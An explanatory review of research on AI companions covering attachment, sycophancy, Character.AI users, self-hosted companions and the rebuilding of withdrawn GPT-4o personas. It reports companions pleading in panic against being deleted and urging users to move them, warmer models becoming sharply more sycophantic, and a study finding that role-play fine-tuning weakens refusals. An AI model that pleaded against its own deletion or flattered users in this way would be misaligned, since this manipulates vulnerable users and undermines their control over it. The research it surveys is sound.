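Chandra and colleagues' model suggests that the two explanations are compatible to some degree. Vulnerability sets the odds a person initially gives an idea, and the conversation multiplies them. A man who is sleepless and manic may already think an idea is as likely as not, and twelve agreeable replies are then enough to convince him. Someone who finds the same idea absurd will probably never raise it. This is an interpretation of the model, which Chandra and colleagues did not test on patients, and it includes sleep, drugs and mood only through their effect on the starting odds.

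The clinical evidence remains thin. The scoping review found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated patients. *Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review of possible mechanisms, acknowledges that little is known about how these delusions develop. Au Yeung and colleagues weigh whether AI-related psychosis should be a separate diagnosis. This would help doctors notice and count cases, but it might define a disease from a handful of anecdotes, when doctors can already record a chatbot as a trigger under existing diagnoses.

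Whatever the label, they recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history" from new patients. If doctors also recorded which model a patient used and whose computer it ran on, cases involving self-hosted models could begin to appear in the evidence.

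## Do people become attached to an AI that has nothing to sell?

Few people who talk to chatbots become delusional, but many grow fond of them, and this began before chatbots were a business. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords in what a person typed and used them to turn the sentence into a reply, so "I am unhappy" could become "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it alone.

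ELIZA learned nothing from its users, and nobody gained if they used it for longer. People can therefore confide in a program without commercial encouragement. But the anecdote doesn't show whether a bond would have lasted, or which features of the program's replies would have strengthened it.

A better test is for one noncommercial deployer to give some people a warmer chatbot than others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,534 British adults. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B and had no product to sell.

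### A dial for warmth

The team varied the model's relationship-seeking behavior, meaning behavior that invites a personal bond, such as humor, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They used a steering vector instead of a written instruction. An instruction would have been simpler, but participants can often override one with their own requests.

As Llama processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations at one layer, the 31st, while the model was working:

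**New activations = old activations + λ × steering vector**

The multiplier λ sets how much of the steering vector is added to the model's activations. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the steering vector were 0.4 and 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the activations would become 2.2 and −0.7. With λ at −1, they would become 1.6 and −1.6, which pushes the model's replies in the opposite direction.

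The team had three models write thousands of test cases to find the vector, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. Training then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. Llama's own parameters stayed as Meta had trained them. The trials used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (Llama's default) to +1 (very warm). In a preliminary experiment with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed about equally coherent.

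Participants also could not easily change how much the model behaved like a companion. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to act like a close friend or more like a tool, strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points. This makes the experiment better controlled but less like home use, where people can ask a companion to tone it down.

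Making the AI warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of warmth than the trials used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from agreement and praise rather than from invitations to a relationship.

### What the team randomized

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses. It also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

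These comparisons support different conclusions:

| Comparison | Randomized? | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer or colder model | Yes | The model's behavior |
| Emotional or political topics | Yes | The kind of conversation |
| Memory of earlier chats or none | Yes | The memory |
| A month of chats or one session | No | The extra chats, or differences between the two groups |
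| First week or last week | No | Repeated use, or anything else that changed during the month |

The trial can show what makes people more attached to a chatbot, but it cannot directly measure persistent harm because no group went entirely without AI.

### People liked the warm models less and missed them more

Each Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This rating, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was 6.04 points higher with the warmer models (λ above 0) than with the colder ones (λ below 0). The team assigned the values of λ at random and had no commercial interest in the result, so the model's behavior caused this difference without a profit-seeking deployer.

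The topic also mattered. The table gives the effects of randomly assigned warmth and topic on the other main ratings, in points out of 100.

| Rating | Warmer minus colder model | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | +3.52 |
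| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship later | +5.83 | +7.50 |

Warmth did more to make the AI seem like a friend, but talking about personal matters had about three times as much effect on reliance as warmth did. A user who runs a model at home can choose a colder one, but will still rely on it more if they talk about their marriage than if they talk about tax policy. In the political chats, however, the model argued one side of each issue, so they were not neutral small talk.

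Participants could easily tell whether the model had memory, but memory had little effect. It made people see the AI as only slightly more of a friend (by 2.98 points). Even without memory, people felt that the warmer models' replies were more personal. Turning off a companion's memory is therefore unlikely to make a home user much less attached, at least in the first month.

Separation distress, liking and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at the maximum. People may find a chatbot off-putting when it displays too much emotion or claims to have lived a human life.

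People became most attached at the dose they liked best. A company that tunes its chatbot for popularity could therefore reach this dose without aiming for dependence. A hobbyist who keeps adjusting a character until it feels right would probably end up near it too.

In the first session, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer models and grown to like the colder ones. First impressions therefore overstate how much people will enjoy warmth after a month, and so do the judgments of short exchanges that developers usually train models on.

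Current models are already fairly close to the level of relationship-seeking that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, including open-weight ones. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28. Someone who downloads a recent model may therefore get more warmth than Llama 3.1 gives by default.

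### Distress rose with the cold models too

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the groups. From the first Friday to the fourth, that is about 5.8 points (3 × 1.92), nearly as much as the difference between warm and cold models. Distress rose faster with warmer models, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ, but it also rose among people using models that Kirk and colleagues had steered away from relationships.

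The evidence that conversation alone creates attachment, whatever the chatbot's manner, is weaker than the evidence that warmth does. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They may have become more attached over the month, or just noticed that something was ending. They were also about to lose income, since the study paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week. The approaching end of the study cannot explain the 6.04-point gap between warm and cold models, because it applied equally to both.

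After the last session, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, a small staged version of what happened to users of GPT-4o. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing extra. Even so, 44% did it, and they reported much higher separation distress than those who left immediately (65.6 against 35.9).

Farewells were a poor measure of how warmth affected people, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth. People who had chatted for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had chatted once, but the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness.

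### One more person in 23

Averages can hide people whose attachment grows as their enjoyment fades. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between "liking" an experience and "wanting" to repeat it, since people can crave something they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the AI, and wanting by separation distress.

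Liking the AI and wanting it both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependence.

Warmth made this last pattern more common. The researchers express the effect as the number of people who would have to use a warmer model instead of a colder one for one more person to show it:

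**Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the warmer model − share affected with the colder model)**

The result was 23, a difference of 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.3 percentage points. With the odds ratio the team reports, this implies that about 21% of people showed the pattern with colder models and 25% with warmer ones. Emotional topics had the same effect as warmth. For people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with those who had neither, the number was 11, a difference of about 9 points. Of the trial's conditions, that combination most resembles an AI companion.

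The word "harm" in the formula's name is too strong for what the trial measured. The classification depends only on whether each person's ratings went up or down, so someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly counts as wanting the AI more and liking it less. The last-week rise in distress would push people toward this category at every dose. The comparison between doses is still fair, but the 23.0% does not estimate how many people were becoming dependent.

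### No lasting benefit

Friendships also lose their novelty as they deepen, and attachment to a warm chatbot is no cause for concern if people miss it because it is good for them. To check whether it is, Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined these measures into scores for emotional and social health.

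Warmer models produced no measurable benefit on either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. A benefit at the upper end of that range would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Warmer models improved people's mood by 2.53 points right after a chat, but this effect shrank over the month. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer models.

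Talking about emotional topics left people slightly worse off than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotions for a month had almost the same emotional health, while those who discussed politics had better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. So the emotional chats may not have hurt people, but only taken time that a more stimulating conversation would have filled better. This interpretation depends on the comparison with the one-session group, which the team did not randomize. The published margin of error for the political group's 0.09 estimate is also oddly lopsided, at 0.08 to 0.25, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

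After a month with a warm model, people's ratings of how conscious AI seems were 11.01 points higher than with a colder model, and their belief that AI really is conscious was 4.93 points higher. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief a month later. Users can therefore come to believe more strongly that a companion is conscious even when its deployer has no reason to encourage this.

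### How far the trial resembles life with a companion

The participants were a cross-section of British adults who took part for pay, not people who had gone looking for a companion, although 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Payment kept nearly everyone in the trial, which protects the comparison between doses. But the trial therefore cannot show who would have kept using the AI without being paid, or who would have stayed up late into the night to use it.

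Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes add up to only 100 to 200 minutes in a month, which some companion users probably spend in a day. Chats this short can hardly replace an evening with friends, so the lack of measurable damage to social health is weak evidence that heavy use is safe.

The trial could also easily miss severe harm to the people most attached to a chatbot, because a general sample contains few of them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, a figure cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in its discussion of dependence. That would be roughly a million people worldwide, but only about three in a sample of 2,028. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in over 3 million conversations, that a small number of users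 accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs.

Meta's training is harder to account for because every version of Llama in the trial had it. The steering vector changed how warm Llama was but did not undo Meta's preference training. People grew attached to even the cold versions, which could have been due to conversation itself or to some tendency of Llama's that the steering vector didn't change. Running the same trial on versions of a fully open model from before and after preference training would help separate these explanations.

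The team also had one interest in keeping people talking. In a separate test of the model's influence, participants discussed with it each week whether they were willing to continue in the study. The results are not in the paper. Participants at every dose did this task, so it doesn't undermine the main comparison, but it makes the setting slightly less neutral than it seems.

### The choice of model

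Home users cannot easily buy a dial like the one in the trial, but they can choose among models, including the two extremes of the *INTIMA* test, the warm Gemma-3 and the more reserved Phi-4.

Kaffee and colleagues based their prompts on 53 detailed accounts by Reddit users of their bonds with ChatGPT. When a user suggested a name, Gemma-3 replied that the idea was lovely and made their conversations feel more personal. When a user expressed romantic feelings, Phi-4 replied that it was not a person and had no feelings or consciousness.

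Both models come from large companies, and neither company ran its model as a companion service in the test. The difference therefore reflects how the developers trained the models, and ownership does not predict it.

A model can also set boundaries in one situation and drop them in another. All four models in the test explained their technical limits when a user said the AI was growing or learning. Claude-4 was the most likely to refuse a human role when a user expressed intimacy, but when users disclosed loneliness or distress, it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Their results for o3-mini fit this conclusion poorly, since o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude-4 did.

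The test covers only one reply to each prompt and doesn't measure whether people become attached. It shows a home user how a model behaves at first, but not whether it will be clingy after three months. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that such differences in manner do affect people, but nobody has run their trial with Gemma-3 and Phi-4.

### Heavy users of Character.AI

People who already use AI companions are more like the population of concern than paid volunteers are. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Overall, people who used it more intensely reported higher well-being, but the 11.8% who said they used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest.

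More intense use went with higher well-being only among people with motives other than companionship. For them, each step up in intensity went with a rise of 0.30 in the well-being score. Among those seeking companionship, the figure was 0.31 lower, or practically zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so the heaviest users in this group were not clearly worse off than the lighter ones.

The contrast was stronger for self-disclosure. Users who were more willing to share personal matters had lower well-being if they were seeking companionship (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30) and slightly higher well-being if they were not (0.08). Both contrasts appeared when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for using a chatbot, but neither was statistically significant when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship instead.

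The difficulty is that unhappy people have more to disclose. Among the donated conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was probably doing badly before using it. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot, and people with few close ties tend to have lower well-being whether or not they use AI.

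Stanford's news article about the survey, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The survey measured everyone's well-being only once, so it cannot show that opening up was the cause, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

In the same article, Dora Zhao, one of the researchers, suggests that part of the explanation may be that companions are designed to promote engagement. The survey cannot test that idea either. Every participant used the same company's service, so the company's motive cannot by itself explain why some users fared worse than others. It could still harm everyone a little, or harm lonely people more, but finding out would require a comparable group of users on a service without that motive.

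A later, longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them intensively, confiding in them and treating them as companions a year later. But their initial use did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and how much people were using chatbots at the second survey.

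The link was indirect, through continued use and time spent with other people. Those who were still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), which was in turn associated with lower well-being (0.14). The indirect effect is the product of the two coefficients, −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations. This fits the worry that AI companions displace human company, but the effect is tiny on average.

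The order of events is also uncertain, even though the surveys were a year apart, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside later chatbot use. The data would look the same if people had turned to a chatbot after their friends moved away. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. The researchers also had no way to know whether Character.AI changed its models during the year.

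If people who ran their own companions showed the same pattern, that would be a reason to doubt that Character.AI's business model was responsible. But it would not show that the companions caused the low well-being, since people who are already lonely can also seek company on their own computers.

### Relief from loneliness

Short experiments give a more favorable picture. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after a session with an AI companion. The session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness over a week of use. People also underestimated how much the conversations would help.

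The benefit doesn't seem to depend on a company either. In one experiment, researchers compared an empathetic companion they had designed with an assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could do only simple tasks. Whether people felt heard best explained the relief. In the British trial, warmth strongly increased a similar feeling, that the AI understood them, along with separation distress. It may therefore be hard for an AI to comfort people without making them attached to it, whether a company or a user chooses how warm it is.

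Talking to a person may still be better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The review also cites a six-week study of college students in which a companion app designed for wellness improved users' well-being relative to that of students who did not get the app.

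Longer trials have found less. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly, but so did time spent socializing. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so other causes, such as holidays, could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose to spend that extra time, so lonelier people may have talked for longer.

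That study also complicates the link between warmth and attachment. People used an emotionally expressive voice version of ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. Yet at equal amounts of use, people with the expressive voice reported less emotional dependence than people who typed. Because the voice led people to talk for longer, adjusting for time may have removed part of its effect. Speech also differs from text in many ways besides warmth, so the result doesn't contradict the British trial. It does show that an engaging design doesn't always increase dependence by every measure.

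*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) comes closest to the comparison needed to show persistent harm. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, so the study measures the total effect of a commercial companion against a non-AI activity. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

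This is some evidence against large average harm from brief daily use, even with a company in charge. If the total harm is small, the company and other causes may each contribute little on average. But 183 people are too few to detect a small effect or a rare severe one. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it affected their relationships with family and friends more, and people with a stronger desire for connection were more likely to see it as humanlike.

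The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI companions mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The same person can feel less lonely in an experiment that measures loneliness right after a chat and later be counted in a survey as a lonely heavy user.

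People may also respond to the same chatbot in opposite ways. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that chatbots intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to them. Interviews cannot establish that the AI caused the change, but such an effect would help explain why trials find so little on average. If a companion made 10 people in 100 happier and 10 others unhappier by the same amount, the average would not change, and owning the computer it ran on would not help those who became unhappier.

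## What happens when people build and host their own companions?

In the British trial, researchers set how warm the chatbot was, and participants could do little to change it. People who build their own companions can change almost everything about them, which frees them from a company's decisions. But they can also keep adjusting a companion until it pleases them, which is much of what a company does when it trains a chatbot for engagement.

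### The parts of a homemade companion

A community-hosted companion needs a model, a chat program and a written description of a character. SillyTavern is a free chat program with more than 300 contributors. It contains no AI of its own, so it sends text to whichever model the user connects and displays the reply.

The character is a "card", a set of written instructions for the model. SillyTavern's *FAQ* gives the example of Amanda, a volleyball player on her gap year. A user who wants Amanda to be friendly adds that she is "extremely cheerful and outgoing", then writes the greeting that opens the chat. Users can also import characters that other people have written.

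The model stores nothing between messages, so the program has to supply the companion's memory. With each new message, the program sends the model the card and as much of the earlier conversation as fits. It can add a summary of older chats, notes about people and places, and passages from stored documents. The user can read and rewrite all of this.

Users can also change the conversation after it has happened. SillyTavern's *Chatting*, a page of the program's manual, explains that users who dislike a reply can "swipe" to get a different one. They can edit any message, including the companion's, hide a message from the model, or go back to a saved point and continue the story differently. With some models, they can click on a word in the latest reply, see which other words were likely there, and have the model rewrite the rest of the reply starting from one of them.

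Running the model at home takes a graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory, and, according to SillyTavern, models run at home write worse dialogue than paid services. The program therefore also connects to company models, so people can build a companion without hosting it.

| Arrangement | What the user decides | What a company can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | The character, within the app's limits | Everything |
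| Own chat program with a company's closed model | Character, memories and which replies stay | The model and its filters |
| Own chat program with an open-weight model on a rented server | The same, and which host runs the model | The hosting, but not the model file |
| Own chat program with an open-weight model at home | All of it | Nothing that is already on the disk |

### How much role-play runs on open-weight models

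The largest set of usage figures comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to more than 300 models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from this traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, followed by programming at roughly 15 to 20%.

The 52% is a share of tokens, not of people. A chat program usually resends the whole conversation with every message, so long chats use disproportionately many tokens. If each of 50 exchanges adds 200 tokens, the model processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens for a conversation only 10,000 tokens long. A small number of devoted users could therefore account for much of the role-play.

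The figure also comes from a small sample. Software sorted about 0.25% of requests by topic, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each, and consistent labels go back only to May 2025. The figure is also an average across models that differ widely. Role-play made up about 33% of tokens on Chinese open-weight models. If Chinese and other open-weight models carried about equal traffic, as they did over the year as a whole, the share on the others would have been around 70%.

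Role-play is not the same as companionship. Across all models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens concerned role-playing games, 15.6% fell under resources for writers and 15.4% were adult content. No label identifies conversations with an AI companion, such as an AI husband.

The figures also exclude models run on home computers, because all of this traffic passed through OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people are most likely to host themselves, where no central service can count their use. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when people pay for access to open-weight models, they use them heavily for characters and stories. Closed models still handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May.

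### Doing the scorer's job by hand

Chai's scorer automatically picked one of several candidate replies. A home user does the same by hand when they swipe through replies and keep a favorite.

Suppose 30% of a model's replies flatter the user. She draws three replies each time and keeps a flattering one whenever she gets one. All three are plain with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so she ends up with flattery in about 66% of cases:

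**Chance of at least one flattering reply = 1 − (share of plain replies)^(number of draws)**

The model hasn't changed, and no company has tuned it. But the result depends on her taste, and most people's taste is probably less extreme. The table compares her with someone who mildly prefers flattery and someone who dislikes it, assuming each draw is independent.

| Replies drawn | Keeps flattery whenever it appears | Twice as likely to pick a given flattering reply as a given plain one | Keeps a plain reply whenever one appears |
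|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 42% | 0.2% |

A user who dislikes flattery can therefore remove nearly all of it by swiping, while one who mildly prefers it will get only slightly more.

The effect can grow as the chat continues, because the model bases its next reply on a conversation that includes the reply she kept but not the ones she rejected. If a history full of praise raised the share of flattering replies from 30% to 40%, three draws would include at least one flattering reply 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). She can go further by editing the companion's message to add the praise herself, and the model will continue from there.

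She has also chosen the model and the character before the first reply arrives. She then decides whether to accept each reply or swipe for another, the same judgment that Chai found so useful for bringing people back.

Unlike a user who hosts her own companion, a company can compare thousands of users and discover tactics that work without anyone noticing, such as ending a chat with a teaser. The user can select only for qualities she notices. Swiping to choose among replies also doesn't change the model's parameters, so her next character starts afresh unless she reuses the old chat.

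There seems to be no published record of which replies home users keep, so nobody knows which column of the table describes them best. Some companion users don't want constant agreement. One survey respondent in *Large Language Lovers* was pleased that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" after the move to GPT-5, and the paper suggests that people may find a companion more authentic when it disagrees. Some users also avoid steering their companions. One interviewee encouraged hers to define his own identity and hesitated to control him. However, most of these people used commercial chatbots, and people who install a program with many controls may be more eager to use them.

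### Readers, writers and hosts

Someone who rejects two of a chatbot's replies and keeps the third may be behaving like a novelist choosing between drafts. SillyTavern presents itself as a tool for this kind of fiction, with examples such as a Go instructor in medieval Japan or a bank robbery with Wonder Woman. Writing the character, correcting its lines and restarting the scene all remind the user that it is fiction. If users are acting as authors, a devoted or jealous character is no more alarming than one in a romance novel, and they can close the program at any time.

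The characters on Character.AI partly support this view. Users write them and a company hosts them, so the texts show what users ask for before the company's model adds anything. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million of these characters for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They closely examined 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random, and read 2,078 Reddit posts by users.

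The two main uses they found were making up stories in a fantasy setting and intimate role-play. Neither fits the usual picture of a lonely person seeking a friend. The role-play was often with a young man who has power over the user, and many of these characters involved violence or unequal power. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* likewise found that greetings often cast the user as the less powerful party, and it linked about one character in four to an existing fictional world or fan community.

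So the controlling boyfriend is often a user's idea, and his character card could be moved to a home computer. But Kieserman and colleagues point out that the texts reveal only what writers want, not how the chatbot behaves. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* found that only 33% of characters had a long description and 4% a full definition, so for many characters the company's model had to make up most of the personality from a greeting and a line or two. Separating the writer's influence from the host's would require running the same characters on several models and comparing the replies.

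On Reddit, some users complained that characters turned sexual or violent when they didn't want it, and others that the characters held back too much. Kieserman and colleagues found that users didn't agree on whether the platform, the character's creator or the user was responsible for an unwanted reply. Someone who writes a character and runs it at home has fewer others to blame, but can still blame the model's developer.

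The claim that authors can simply stop is harder to accept, because some people who use these characters evidently feel unable to quit. The Reddit sample includes 830 posts from a forum about "addiction" to chatbots and from keyword searches for the word. The researchers looked specifically for such posts, so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is.

Technical knowledge may not protect them either. Interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* tended to learn more about the technology as their relationships deepened, although one thought that people in role-play relationships would rely on their companions less if they understood how language models work. In the mathematical model of delusional spirals, knowing that the bot flatters reduced the danger but didn't remove it.

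### Rebuilding a companion that a company withdrew

Many people who host their own companion began on a company's service and looked for an alternative when the company changed or withdrew it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users tried to build replacements. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users setting up their own versions with OpenAI's API and using GPT-4o itself to train them.

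Replacements that use OpenAI's API still depend on the company, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* promised only advance notice before any API retirement. A separate model trained on GPT-4o's answers would avoid this dependence, but it would probably copy some of GPT-4o's flattery along with its warmth. When OLMo 3 was trained on another model's answers, it similarly picked up a habit of giving way.

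Some people campaigning for the release of GPT-4o want a replacement that interrupts users less than the original did. *999*, an update to their petition, describes local assistants that "don't interrupt grief or pathologize loops". An abrupt safety message can hurt a grieving person, but someone in a delusional spiral may need the interruption. Here users propose to remove it without any commercial pressure to do so. The organizers had not finished their guides, so the update shows what they want but is not evidence that anyone runs such an assistant.

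People also disagree about whether a companion can survive such a move. Users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) often treated the companion as separate from the model, and one said of a companion moved to another service, "now he's running in Kindroid". Many of the GPT-4o users in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) felt that the companion could not be separated from the model, and one wrote that without it "he's not Rui". Downloading a different model would not help someone who feels this way.

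Most people who move their companions don't host them on their own computers. Of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers*, one moved a companion to a local model, while others chose rival services such as Claude, Grok or Gemini. They copied their memory logs and instructions to the new system. Many said their companion had encouraged the move. One companion's messages expressed panic, and another's described being "afraid of disappearing".

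Engagement optimization probably doesn't explain these pleas, since OpenAI had no commercial reason to have ChatGPT send its customers to a competitor. More likely, the model was continuing a love story in which one partner was about to vanish. A self-hosted model with the same conversation history could write the same pleas whenever its user thought about deleting it.

In a larger example, five Chinese government agencies issued rules for human-like AI services in April 2026. Before the rules took effect on July 15, several companies restricted or shut down characters that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89 posts about these changes on the social network RedNote, along with more than 3,400 comments and replies. The paper does not claim that the rules forced any particular shutdown, because other services kept running with adjustments.

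Some users rebuilt their companions through APIs, other people's chat programs or local models. They reformatted old chats, rewrote instructions and tested whether the new version could recall shared memories. The result often disappointed them. One person felt that the companion had become "someone different", and another advised keeping the original account in case access returned. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these users came to depend on a different provider or system without gaining lasting control. Local models offered more control, but not everyone had the equipment or skill to run them.

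The study interprets public posts, so it cannot show how many people succeeded. It does point to a problem for future surveys, because people who go to this much trouble were probably very attached already, and that attachment formed on a company's app. If a survey found strong attachment among people who host their own companions, it could be measuring an effect of the commercial service.

### An open-source service with an owner

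Minh Luong, a developer in London, ran OpenCharacter alone, although its code was open source and users could bring their own models, including ones stripped of safeguards. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that OpenCharacter had 100,000 users by Luong's count.

Luong read many of their chats and found the way people used the service "quite disturbing". Most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play, and the users seemed young, although the service did not collect their ages. Nobody else has analyzed the chats, so this account rests on his impression alone, but he had no obvious reason to make his own product sound bad.

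The average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the service, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Luong had not trained the models that users brought themselves, so his training cannot explain heavy use of those models. His site's design might, because he said the impetus in this business was to "just maximise engagement". He recruited users by posting on Reddit and paying TikTok influencers, and eventually sold the service to a buyer whom the Bureau does not name. Users had chosen the model and the character but had no say in who would own the site that handled their chats.

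Other small services are more openly commercial. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and had nearly 400 users when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to him. Free users get ten messages a day. If someone stops replying for several days, the service automatically emails them a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" These emails serve a subscription business. The free add-on dylan-heartbeat can send similar messages, but the user installs it and can switch it off.

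To judge evidence about user control, it therefore helps to know who runs the server, who can read the chats and who earns money when people keep using the companion.

### How role-play training weakens refusals

Some people go beyond writing a card and train a model to play characters better, then share it for others to download. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, tested how such training affects safety. They trained 95 versions of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each on the dialogue of a different character, and sent them harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, but the role-play versions refused only 74.8% on average, although nobody was trying to remove the safeguards.

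Refusals declined more in models trained to play more villainous characters. But even the model trained to play Po, the friendly hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful tone to justify harmful actions.

The team then trained three models on ten characters and tried a method for limiting the damage. It gives the original model a character's profile, then the same profile with instructions to behave unsafely. If the unsafe instructions make a training answer more likely, the method flags that answer. The model still learns the role from all the examples, but a penalty on the flagged ones keeps it close to its original behavior. The table gives the average refusal rate across three sets of harmful requests.

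| Model | Original | After ordinary role-play training | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The models played their characters about equally well with and without the penalty, so most of the safety loss was not necessary for better role-play. The loss also depended on the starting model, with Gemma losing 6.7 points in ordinary training and Llama losing 22.1. When home users download a role-play model, its safety depends on these choices, which they usually have no way of seeing.

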